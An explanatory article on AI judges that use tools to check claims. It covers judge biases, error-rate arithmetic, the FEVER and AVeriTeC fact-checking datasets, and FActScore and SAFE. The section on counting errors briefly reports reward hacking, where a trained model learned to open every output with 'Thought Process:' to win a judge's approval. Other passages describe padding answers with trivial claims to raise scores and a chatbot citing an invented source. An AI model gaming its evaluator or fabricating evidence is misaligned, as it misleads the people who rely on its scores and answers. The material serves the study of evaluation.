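# AI judges that check claims with tools

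## What it means for an AI judge to check

An AI judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another model. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic metrics, many of which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended writing. A judge without tools can only read the output and reason in text, while one with tools can also run code, search the web, query a system or call a proof checker before deciding.

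### What judges are for, and what sways them

To compare two models, a laboratory can give both the same questions and have a judge pick the better answer to each. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, the judge's score can serve as the reward. Judges can also filter machine-written training data, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A judge can choose among several answers that one model gives to the same question, too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that choosing answers this way raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 71.5% to 90.0%.

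In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output and scores it. In pairwise judging it sees two and names the better, and in listwise judging it sees several and picks the best. Pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), because the judge can compare each answer with the other. But the order of the two answers can affect the verdict, and length and tone can affect it more than in pointwise judging. A judge may also give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side, an inconsistency that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winner is good, since both answers may be wrong.

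Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct. When a judge chooses between two options and only one is right, random guessing scores about 50%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline for its measurements. A pairwise accuracy of 60% is therefore only about 10 percentage points better than guessing.

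Unaided judges can fall to that baseline when a wrong answer is written in a convincing style. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and had a model rewrite the wrong answers with invented citations while the right answers stayed plain. One question asked what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer was that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 78.8% of 500 such pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%.

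References that looked checkable misled the judges much more than a confident tone did, and hard questions cannot explain the difference. Yin and colleagues drew another 500 pairs from the same collection and gave the wrong answers a tone of total certainty instead of citations. On these, the three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. Adding a warning about fake citations to the judges' instructions raised their scores on the pairs with fake citations to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, which still left the weakest judge wrong on about a quarter of them.

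Layout also affects judges' choices, at least when the answers differ in nothing else. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The judges that Yin and colleagues tested did far better against fancy formatting (91.2% to 97.6% correct), but each of their pairs contained a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, so the answers differed in more than layout.

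Some of these weaknesses are fading. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that language-model judges of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when two answers swap places. But the improvement is uneven. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its panel, still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. Having several judges vote does little to help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite an estimate that nine leading judges together are worth about two independent votes. A panel that only reads still lacks information from outside the text.

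### The four steps of a check

A check, as the term is used here, is a test of one property of an output whose result comes from outside the judge. You and colleagues write an unaided judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under judgment, C is whatever else the judge receives (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Everything the verdict can rest on is already in x, in C or in what the model learned in training. For a judge that checks, they replace the single function with a loop:

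aₜ ~ π(sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the judge's notes at round t. A policy π picks the next action aₜ from the notes, Ω returns the result oₜ, and u writes that result into the notes. When the loop ends, g turns the notes into the verdict. (Their definition is wider than the one above because it also includes judges that reconsider their view after reading another judge's reasoning.) The four functions correspond to choosing the claim to test, running the test, reading the result and reaching the verdict. In many systems a language model does all of these except running the test, so a tool-using judge still relies on a model's judgment for most steps.

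A judge has to choose which claims to test. The answer about the phone contains at least two: that Sokolov and colleagues published such a paper in 2021, and that overcharging kills phones. A judge that tests only the first may find a real paper by someone named Sokolov, perhaps even one on batteries, and still not know whether overcharging kills phones. It assumes that the claim it tests is the one that determines whether the answer is right, and that the claims it doesn't test are sound. The choice can also be to test nothing. In the system that Findeis and colleagues built, a language model first answers questions about the text, such as whether running code would help to assess it. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools.

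Running the test is the step that brings in new information. Trusting the result means trusting the tool and everything it depends on, such as the pages a search engine has indexed, the inputs somebody chose for a program, or the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study whose researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad training labels. Of those answers, 16.4% were actually correct but had been marked wrong because the official answers were incomplete or the comparison with them had failed.

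**Reading the result.** Tools rarely return "true" or "false", so the judge has to interpret their output. A search may return passages about something slightly different, and a program may crash because a library is missing rather than because the answer is wrong. Findeis and colleagues say that their fact-checking tool relies on a language model to judge the search results and does not otherwise verify what the web pages state. The weakness for confident, well-referenced prose can return here, because the style of the pages can influence the judge.

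A judge can establish the right facts and still reach the wrong verdict. Yin and colleagues had judges criticise their own first decision and then decide again. One question concerned Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on vaccination and autism. In its critique, the model recognised the paper as fraudulent but still defended choosing the answer that relied on it, saying that this answer addressed the question more directly. The second decision corrected only 28 of the 106 citation pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had first got wrong. These judges used no outside tools, but a judge with a search engine also has to base its verdict on what it finds.

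Information can also be lost between steps. The code tool in Findeis and colleagues' system may write several tests and run them in turn, but it passes only its last conclusion to the model that gives the verdict. That model therefore cannot detect whether one of the tests was badly written.

### What each kind of tool can decide

In a survey, You et al. counted the tools in 34 tool-using judges and found that code execution and search were by far the most common. Formal checkers are rarer, but they give the strictest results. Some systems combine all three. The January 2026 version of the survey lists one, VerifiAgent, which has a search engine, a Python interpreter and a theorem prover.

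Code execution shows what a program did on given inputs, so it is good for checking arithmetic, output format, and programs that come with tests. It cannot show what the program would do on inputs nobody tried, or whether the tests express what the user wanted. A specification is an explicit statement of what a correct output must satisfy. A set of tests is a specification, and it may be badly written, as some tests in a well-known software benchmark are.

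Search lets the judge check facts that it does not know or that have changed since its training, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. It can show that a source supports or contradicts a claim, but the source may be wrong. If no page mentions a claim, the claim may be false or merely obscure.

A formal checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow by fixed rules. Its acceptance is about as close to certainty as any check comes, but Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof establishes only the formal statement. The checker does not guarantee that this statement expresses the intended problem, so the translation from ordinary language has to be taken on trust. They cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are correct.

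None of these tools measures whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful. Findeis and colleagues point out that a judge that checks only correctness will miss what separates a merely correct answer from an excellent one. This is one reason their system runs its tools first and then asks a language model for the final preference.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that accepts or rejects single answers can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). The two errors need separate counts because checkers differ in which one they make more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program that compared final answers with the key passed no wrong answers but failed 10.4% of the right ones. Such programs can reject "1/2" when the key has "0.5". A language model doing the same job passed 33.6%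 of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones.

How much these rates matter depends on how the judge is used. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a judge without tools passes 20% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. Suppose also that adding a tool halves the share of wrong answers the judge passes, to 10%, and changes nothing else.

| | Wrong answers passed (of 300) | Right answers passed (of 700) | All passed | Wrong share of passed answers |
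|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 60 | 630 | 690 | 8.7% |
| Judge with tool | 30 | 630 | 660 | 4.5% |

Accuracy rises only from 87% to 90%, and a judge that passed everything would score 70%. But someone who uses only the passed answers now sees about half as many mistakes. The judge still rejects 70 right answers, which matters little if answers are quick to produce but a lot if each took hours of work.

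The same judge's passes are much less reliable on harder material. If 700 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge passes 140 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so 34% of the answers it passes are wrong. With the tool, the share is 21%. A user therefore can't tell how far to trust a passed answer from the judge's error rates alone.

Comparing models raises a different difficulty, because there the quantity of interest is the pass rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula

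p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where p is the share of answers the judge passes, θ is the share that are really right, q₁ is the judge's rate of passing right answers and q₀ its rate of failing wrong ones. In the example p is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, almost exactly the true 70%, but only because false passes and false fails happen to cancel out. With the tool p drops to 66%, further from the truth, although the judge has improved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which imperfect judges flatter weak models and mark down strong ones. The remedy is to estimate q₁ and q₀ on a sample that humans have graded and then solve the formula for θ.

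The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Here that factor is 0.7 without the tool, so a true lead of ten points is measured as seven, and 0.8 with the tool. Gupta and Joshi find the same factor in reinforcement learning, where it scales the strength of the training signal as long as the judge's errors are random.

In training, though, a judge's errors often are not random, and its error rates change. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first and 17% once the model producing them had become stronger. In another experiment, the judge tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A tool that halves the errors a judge misses on a fixed set of answers may help much less in training, if the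 model can learn to produce the errors that the judge still misses.

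## FEVER and the fact-checking pipelines built before large language models

Before large language models, researchers built fact-checkers as chains of separate programs. One program picks out claims worth checking, a second finds documents that may be relevant, a third selects sentences from them, and a fourth decides whether those sentences support or refute the claim. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that most work on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, uses the last three stages. A judge that searches for evidence has to make the same decisions, and the older systems are useful to study because their builders could measure each stage separately.

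### Finding claims worth checking

Professional fact-checkers need about a day to research and write up one claim, according to Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017) in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, so they have to choose which claims to check. The paper's system, ClaimBuster, scores sentences by how likely they are to contain a factual claim worth checking. Hassan and colleagues trained it on sentences from US presidential debates, which paid participants had sorted into three classes: sentences with no factual claim ("But I think it's time to talk about the future"), sentences with a factual claim that nobody needs to check ("Next Tuesday is Election day"), and sentences with a factual claim that people would want checked ("Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive").

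ClaimBuster learned from words, parts of speech and names. Numbers were a strong hint, since 45% of the check-worthy sentences contained one, compared with 6% of the non-factual ones. Of the sentences it marked as check-worthy, 72% actually were, and it found 67% of all the check-worthy sentences. It also tended to agree with journalists about what to check. In the 2016 primary debates, it gave the sentences that CNN chose to check an average score of 0.433, and the others 0.258.

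The results were weaker outside debates. In the debate data, 49 of the 50 top-ranked sentences were check-worthy, but in a sample of 1,000 political tweets only 15 of the top 50 were, partly because only 39 tweets in the whole sample were check-worthy. The score measures how closely a sentence resembles the claims people want checked, not whether it is true.

### How annotators wrote FEVER's claims

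For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to write single-fact claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators then rephrased these claims, negated them, swapped one thing for a similar or dissimilar one, or made them more specific or more general. For example, the guidelines turn "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Obama has never been to the UK before" by negation and into "Barack Obama visited France" by swapping one country for another. This produced 185,445 claims, some true and some false.

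In a separate step, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also had to record the Wikipedia sentences that justified their choice. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because the labels describe what Wikipedia shows. They also advised caution. For example, a page that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she could hold two citizenships, so the right label is NotEnoughInfo.

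### One claim through the baseline system

One FEVER claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built would process it in three steps.

The system first compares the claim's words and word pairs with those of every Wikipedia page, giving more weight to rare ones, and keeps the five closest pages. The claim never mentions Los Angeles, but the system has to find the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which lists "Rodney King riots" as another name, and the page on Los Angeles County, which describes it as the country's most populous county.

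Next it ranks the sentences on those five pages in much the same way and keeps five. The five must include both the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and the one that gives the county's rank, because neither supports the claim alone. Annotators had to combine sentences like this for 16.82% of the claims.

Finally, the system joins the five sentences into one passage and passes it to a neural network trained to recognise textual entailment, meaning whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Here the network would have to connect the two sentences through the county's name and output Supported. If the county's rank were missing from the passage, the network might still output Supported, which would be the right label without the evidence for it.

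Most errors occur before the network receives any text. Among the development claims that needed evidence, the five pages contained all of it for 55.30%, and the five sentences for only 44.22%. The network labelled 80.82% of claims correctly when given sentences chosen by humans. Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 failures on the test set. The system had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of them, and in 13.84% it had found suitable evidence but the network had misclassified the claim.

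A strict score gives credit for a correct Supported or Refuted label only if the system also returns a complete set of evidence. On the test set, the baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its strict score was 31.87%. A program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have had a strict score of 33.33%, because the three labels were equally common and NotEnoughInfo requires no evidence.

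Twenty-three teams competed on a separate set of FEVER claims later in 2018, and 19 beat the baseline. The best was UNC-NLP (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*).

| System | Test set | Correct label | Correct label with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always NotEnoughInfo | either | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Baseline | original | 50.91% | 31.87% |
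| Baseline | competition | 48.84% | 27.45% |
| UNC-NLP | competition | 68.21% | 64.21% |

UNC-NLP kept the baseline's three stages but improved the search. It matched the claim's keywords against page titles, ranked the candidate pages using page-view statistics, and trained a neural network to select sentences. Its label accuracy was 4 points higher than its FEVER score, compared with a gap of 21 points for the baseline.

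FEVER's reference annotations were incomplete. After the competition, volunteers reviewed evidence for 618 claims, favouring those that many systems had got wrong. They found that Wikipedia had enough evidence to support or refute 87 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo. The original annotators had missed the relevant sentences, so a system that found them would have lost credit.

### Labelling claims without reading the evidence

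A system can find the right sentences, as the strict score requires, without using them to choose its label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested this by training BERT, an early language model, on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% correctly, against 33.3% by chance. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a similar model labelled 61.50% correctly from claims alone and 88.93% with evidence, so evidence helped a great deal, but much of the score did not depend on it.

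The wording of some claims revealed whether they were true. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, because annotators often made a false claim by negating a true one. To discourage easy negations, Thorne and colleagues' software had highlighted altered claims that contained "not", but annotators then also wrote "failed to" and "refused to", which were just as revealing. Prior knowledge of the world explains less of the models' scores than wording does. Schuster and colleagues also trained a simpler model with random word representations, which carry no prior knowledge, and it still scored 54.1%, against 57.3% with ordinary ones.

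They then built a test in which a model could not predict the label from the claim's wording alone. One original pair was the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a Wikipedia sentence confirming it. To this they added a claim that he is American and a false sentence supporting it. Each claim is supported by one sentence and refuted by the other, so the label depends on which sentence accompanies the claim. On the new pairs, the network that gave the verdicts in UNC-NLP's system scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Guessing would score 50%.

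Some of that fall may instead have occurred because the test requires a model to accept invented evidence that may contradict what it learned in training. But the models clearly relied on the evidence less than their FEVER scores suggested. Giving less weight to revealing phrases during training raised BERT's score only to 61.6%, and the best result that *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists on this test is 66.25%.

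### Evidence that comes from the fact-check itself

FEVER's false claims are alterations of Wikipedia sentences, so Wikipedia usually contains something that contradicts them. False claims that people actually spread are often harder to refute. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No one had published a statement that vaccine production would spare sharks, because no one had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false belief that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

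Glockner and colleagues analysed how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or misleading claims. In 49 cases, the refutation depended on knowing the claimant's source or reasoning. In only 20 did the fact-checkers find evidence that directly contradicted the claim, which is the kind of evidence a pipeline like FEVER's looks for.

Datasets of real claims can hide this difficulty, because the fact-check is already online by the time researchers search the web for evidence. One group of researchers, who call such evidence leaked, examined 16,244 misinformation claims in MultiFC, a dataset with evidence collected through Google, and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of them. A manual check suggested that their method had missed more, since 32 of 100 claims with no detected leak also had leaked evidence.

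Models learned to use leaked evidence. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone, without the claim. It was right for 59.2% of claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% of those without. The two groups had different mixes of ratings, but they confirmed the effect by testing the same claims with both leaked and unleaked evidence. A system like this repeats a human verdict it has found, so it would be of little use for a claim that nobody has checked.

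They therefore required two things of a realistic dataset. The evidence must be sufficient to justify the verdict, and none of it may depend on someone having already checked the claim. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation they surveyed met both conditions.

### AVeriTeC's real claims and web evidence

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own. A second broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them using a search tool limited to web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict. This annotator could not use the fact-check itself as evidence. A third, who saw only the claim and these questions and answers, gave another verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the claim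 was dropped if they still disagreed. The dataset adds a fourth label to FEVER's three, for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but misleading.

The safeguards are not perfect. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

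Scoring is also harder on the open web, where many different pages can establish the same fact. AVeriTeC originally compared a system's questions and answers with the annotators' by word similarity, and counted a verdict only if the similarity reached 0.25. When two groups of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, the similarity between their evidence averaged only 0.22. A careful human could therefore reach the right verdict and still fail the test for using different evidence. The baseline scored 0.15 on this measure, and 0.49 when it used the annotators' evidence instead of its own.

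Scores in the annual AVeriTeC competitions are not comparable from year to year. In the first, 18 of 21 entries beat the baseline and the winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The next year's winner, CTU AIC, scored 33.2%, against 20.2% for the baseline, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) reports. For that second competition, the organisers limited teams to models with publicly available weights that could run on a single graphics processor and return a verdict within about a minute, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025). They also used new test claims and changed how they scored evidence.

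*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists the five leading systems under both the old and new scores. CTU AIC won under the new score but would have come fourth under the old one, and the system with the best old score came fifth under the new one.

The latest competition, in 2026, used claims that combine text with images, such as a genuine photograph with a misleading caption. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that team HUMANE won with a score of 0.5455 and that all six entries in the final phase beat the baseline.

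### What language models changed and what they inherited

Language models first changed how fact-checking systems search. AVeriTeC's baseline used a language model to write questions about each claim and added them to its search queries. The added queries helped, but the searches still often missed useful evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 development claims by hand and found that the searches returned useful evidence for 9, while searching with the annotators' own questions would have returned it for 16.

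Later systems also made less of a distinction between selecting evidence and judging it. HerO 2, Team HUMANE's system from 2025, uses a language model to summarise documents and rewrite answers, whereas FEVER systems could only pick existing sentences. The third-placed system of 2026, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), goes further. It makes one reverse image search for each picture and then one call to a language model for each claim. Having fewer stages makes it simpler to build, but it is harder to tell where a mistake began. A 2026 error study on FEVER and AVeriTeC claims returned to this problem.

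When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested verdict prediction with the annotators' evidence, a version of BERT trained for the task slightly outperformed the two larger language models they tried. Later models need no such training, but they still need evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o without evidence gave the correct verdict for 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims, less than the 61.0% it would have got by always answering "refuted". InFact, which gives the same model retrieved evidence, reached 72.4%.

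The purpose of claim detection changed. Journalists had already chosen the claims in AVeriTeC, but an AI judge often receives a long answer and must first split it into claims, as FActScore and SAFE do.

Language models can invent evidence, which FEVER's pipelines could not do because they could only return existing sentences. When asked about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K, ChatGPT correctly answered that the claim was supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. AVeriTeC's original score could not reliably catch this because it compared a system's answers with the annotators' answers, not with the pages the system cited.

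Verdicts can also leak to newer models and to judges that search the web. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put the newest claims in the test set so that a model whose training data ended earlier could not have been trained on the fact-checks. Those claims date from November 2020 to December 2021, and any model trained on later web pages may have been trained on pages that contain the verdicts. GPT-4o's poor result without evidence suggests that it had memorized few of them, at least for the slightly older development claims. But a judge with open web access can find the fact-check itself, which helps a user check whether a claim is true but makes the test a misleading measure of how well the judge would handle a new claim.

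## FActScore and SAFE, which split an answer into single facts

FEVER's systems received one claim at a time, but a language model's answer can contain dozens, some right and some wrong. Even a sentence is often too large to check as a whole. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method, also called FActScore, splits a text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), uses the same idea but checks the claims with web searches.

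### How FActScore scores a biography

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific facts that nobody disputes. For each one, InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, drafted a list of the atomic claims in the text, and a human annotator corrected the list. A second annotator removed claims that had nothing to do with the person, looked up the rest in the English Wikipedia, and marked each one Supported or Not-supported. The score of a biography y is

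f(y) = (supported claims in y) / (all claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it wrote, ignoring the requests it declined.

One of the models wrote that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. An annotator could split the sentence into the claim that he became a citizen, which Wikipedia supports, and the claim about the date, which it contradicts, so the sentence would score one half. A checker that labels whole sentences would have to reject the whole sentence or use a vague label such as "partly supported".

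The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia, but Min and colleagues say the method does not suit debatable subjects or sources that often conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

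FActScore's label for a claim, supported or unsupported, doesn't always match whether the claim is true. One biography, of the actor Lanny Flaherty, correctly mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore's automated version marked the claim unsupported because it looked only at Flaherty's page. Wikipedia can also be wrong. Min and colleagues found a passage crediting Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for his film *Kick*, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed one.

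The scores from 2023 are mainly of historical interest. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored about 94.5% on the same 183 names, but the test used a more lenient checker and asked for biographies of only about 100 words.

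Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model reads them and answers "True" or "False". Human checkers gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 42.5%. ChatGPT gave them 82.1% without the passages and 47.6% with them.

Min and colleagues report that the automated score comes within 2 points of the human one, but no single version of the checker achieved this for all three models being scored. One version, a small open model combined with a second statistical test, was off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT's answers and 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's. Because the comparison is between overall scores, false passes and false fails can cancel out. As a checker, ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately than the small model, but it often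 estimated the overall score less well because most of its errors were false passes.

### How SAFE searches the web for each claim

FActScore checks each claim against the page of the person it describes, so it can handle a claim such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*". SAFE uses a search engine, which couldn't identify the person from that claim alone, so SAFE adds several steps. Zhao and colleagues and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describe these steps in detail.

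SAFE first uses a language model to split the answer into claims, with FActScore's instructions almost unchanged. The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "his" with "Lanny Flaherty's", and drops claims it judges irrelevant to the user's question. For each remaining claim, it searches Google several times (five by default) and decides whether the results support the claim. Findeis and colleagues later reused SAFE as the fact-checking tool of their judge.

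SAFE's developers tested it on FActScore's biography data, which already had human labels. SAFE agreed with the human raters in 72% of cases, according to the news site ForkLog. VentureBeat reported in *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than human checkers, according to Global Village Space's *Introducing Google DeepMind's superhuman AI system*.

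The developers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The human labels came from freelancers, whom Min and colleagues paid $15 to $25 an hour. No professional fact-checkers took part, so the test cannot show how SAFE compares with them.

The raters also used a narrower source than SAFE, because Min and colleagues had told them to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, a rater who followed the instructions would mark it unsupported, and SAFE would get credit for correcting a human mistake. The press reports do not give the number of such cases among the 100 disagreements.

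Zhao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they let their annotators use the whole internet. Three people labelled 786 claims from the biography task, and the majority label served as ground truth. SAFE matched it for 84.48% of the claims and FActScore for 69.97%. FActScore did worse mainly because the single page it used often lacked the information. SAFE was still wrong on about one claim in six. It cost $0.49 per answer, roughly an eighth of what Min and colleagues had paid for human checking. Each answer took 28.7 minutes, but running the searches in parallel would reduce that.

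### F1@K, which also rewards the number of facts

A model could get a perfect FActScore by stating one obvious fact and stopping. SAFE's developers therefore introduced F1@K, which combines precision (the share of claims that are supported) with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains. Let C be the set of claims in an answer r, and S(r) the number of them that are supported. Then

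P(r) = S(r) / |C|

R_K(r) = min(S(r) / K, 1)

F1@K(r) = 2 · P(r) · R_K(r) / (P(r) + R_K(r)), or 0 if S(r) = 0

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The table shows four invented answers with K set to 20.

| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
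| 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The short answer with five correct claims has perfect precision but scores only 0.4, as intended. The last two rows are harder to defend, because an answer with 12 correct claims and no errors gets the same score as one with 24 correct and 16 unsupported claims, and many readers would much prefer the first.

The choice of K therefore matters a lot. Song and colleagues set it separately for each kind of question, using the median number of claims across all the models' answers, which was 32 for one set of encyclopedic questions and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. A model's score thus depends partly on how much the other models write. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same metric, with GPT-5 as the checking model, but sets K to the median number of supported claims. Its scores would therefore not be directly comparable with Song and colleagues'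 even if the same model did the checking.

In Song and colleagues' tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0, largely because the first wrote about half as many sentences. But longer answers also tend to contain a larger share of errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 500 words instead of 100, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they replaced the first sentence of each biography with a false version and had the model continue. The rest was no less accurate. Precision rose by 2 to 3 points when the model split 400 words between two topics instead of writing them all about one, which suggests that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

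### When the splitting goes wrong

F1@K assumes that the list of claims faithfully represents the answer. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer said that exploring a rainforest is difficult because unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms. A checker turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it unsupported. The original statement was reasonable, and the splitting step introduced the error.

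Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without testing whether one solidified the other. To check the whole sentence, it has to find a source that makes that connection, and search results often don't.

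Other errors come from splitting answers too finely. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. From one description of Longwood House, it extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last is true, so are the other three, so one fact counts four times.

Trivial claims can raise the score without telling the reader anything. An answer with 12 supported and 8 unsupported claims has an F1@20 of 0.6. Adding eight trivial true claims brings it to 20 supported claims out of 28, which raises precision to 0.71, recall to 1, and the score to 0.83, although all eight unsupported claims remain. Song and colleagues show that trivial claims get through but do not measure how much a model could gain by producing them on purpose.

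SAFE's relevance check, which might be expected to remove this kind of padding, also removes useful material. When Song and colleagues ran it on 211 claims from five texts, it dropped 11% of them, and 58% of the dropped claims were relevant. In one case, a user had asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like, and SAFE discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example.

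### Claims that cannot be verified

A search can't confirm or refute some statements in an answer. For example, an explanation of plant pigments might say that betacyanin "is like a superhero cape". FActScore and SAFE treat everything as a claim, so a checker can mark the comparison unsupported and lower the score of a good explanation.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and that evidence could confirm or refute. It ignores advice, opinions, fiction and personal experience. It extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence from stories, compared with more than two from biographies. To work out what words such as "his" refer to, it shows the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after, so it does not need SAFE's separate rewriting step.

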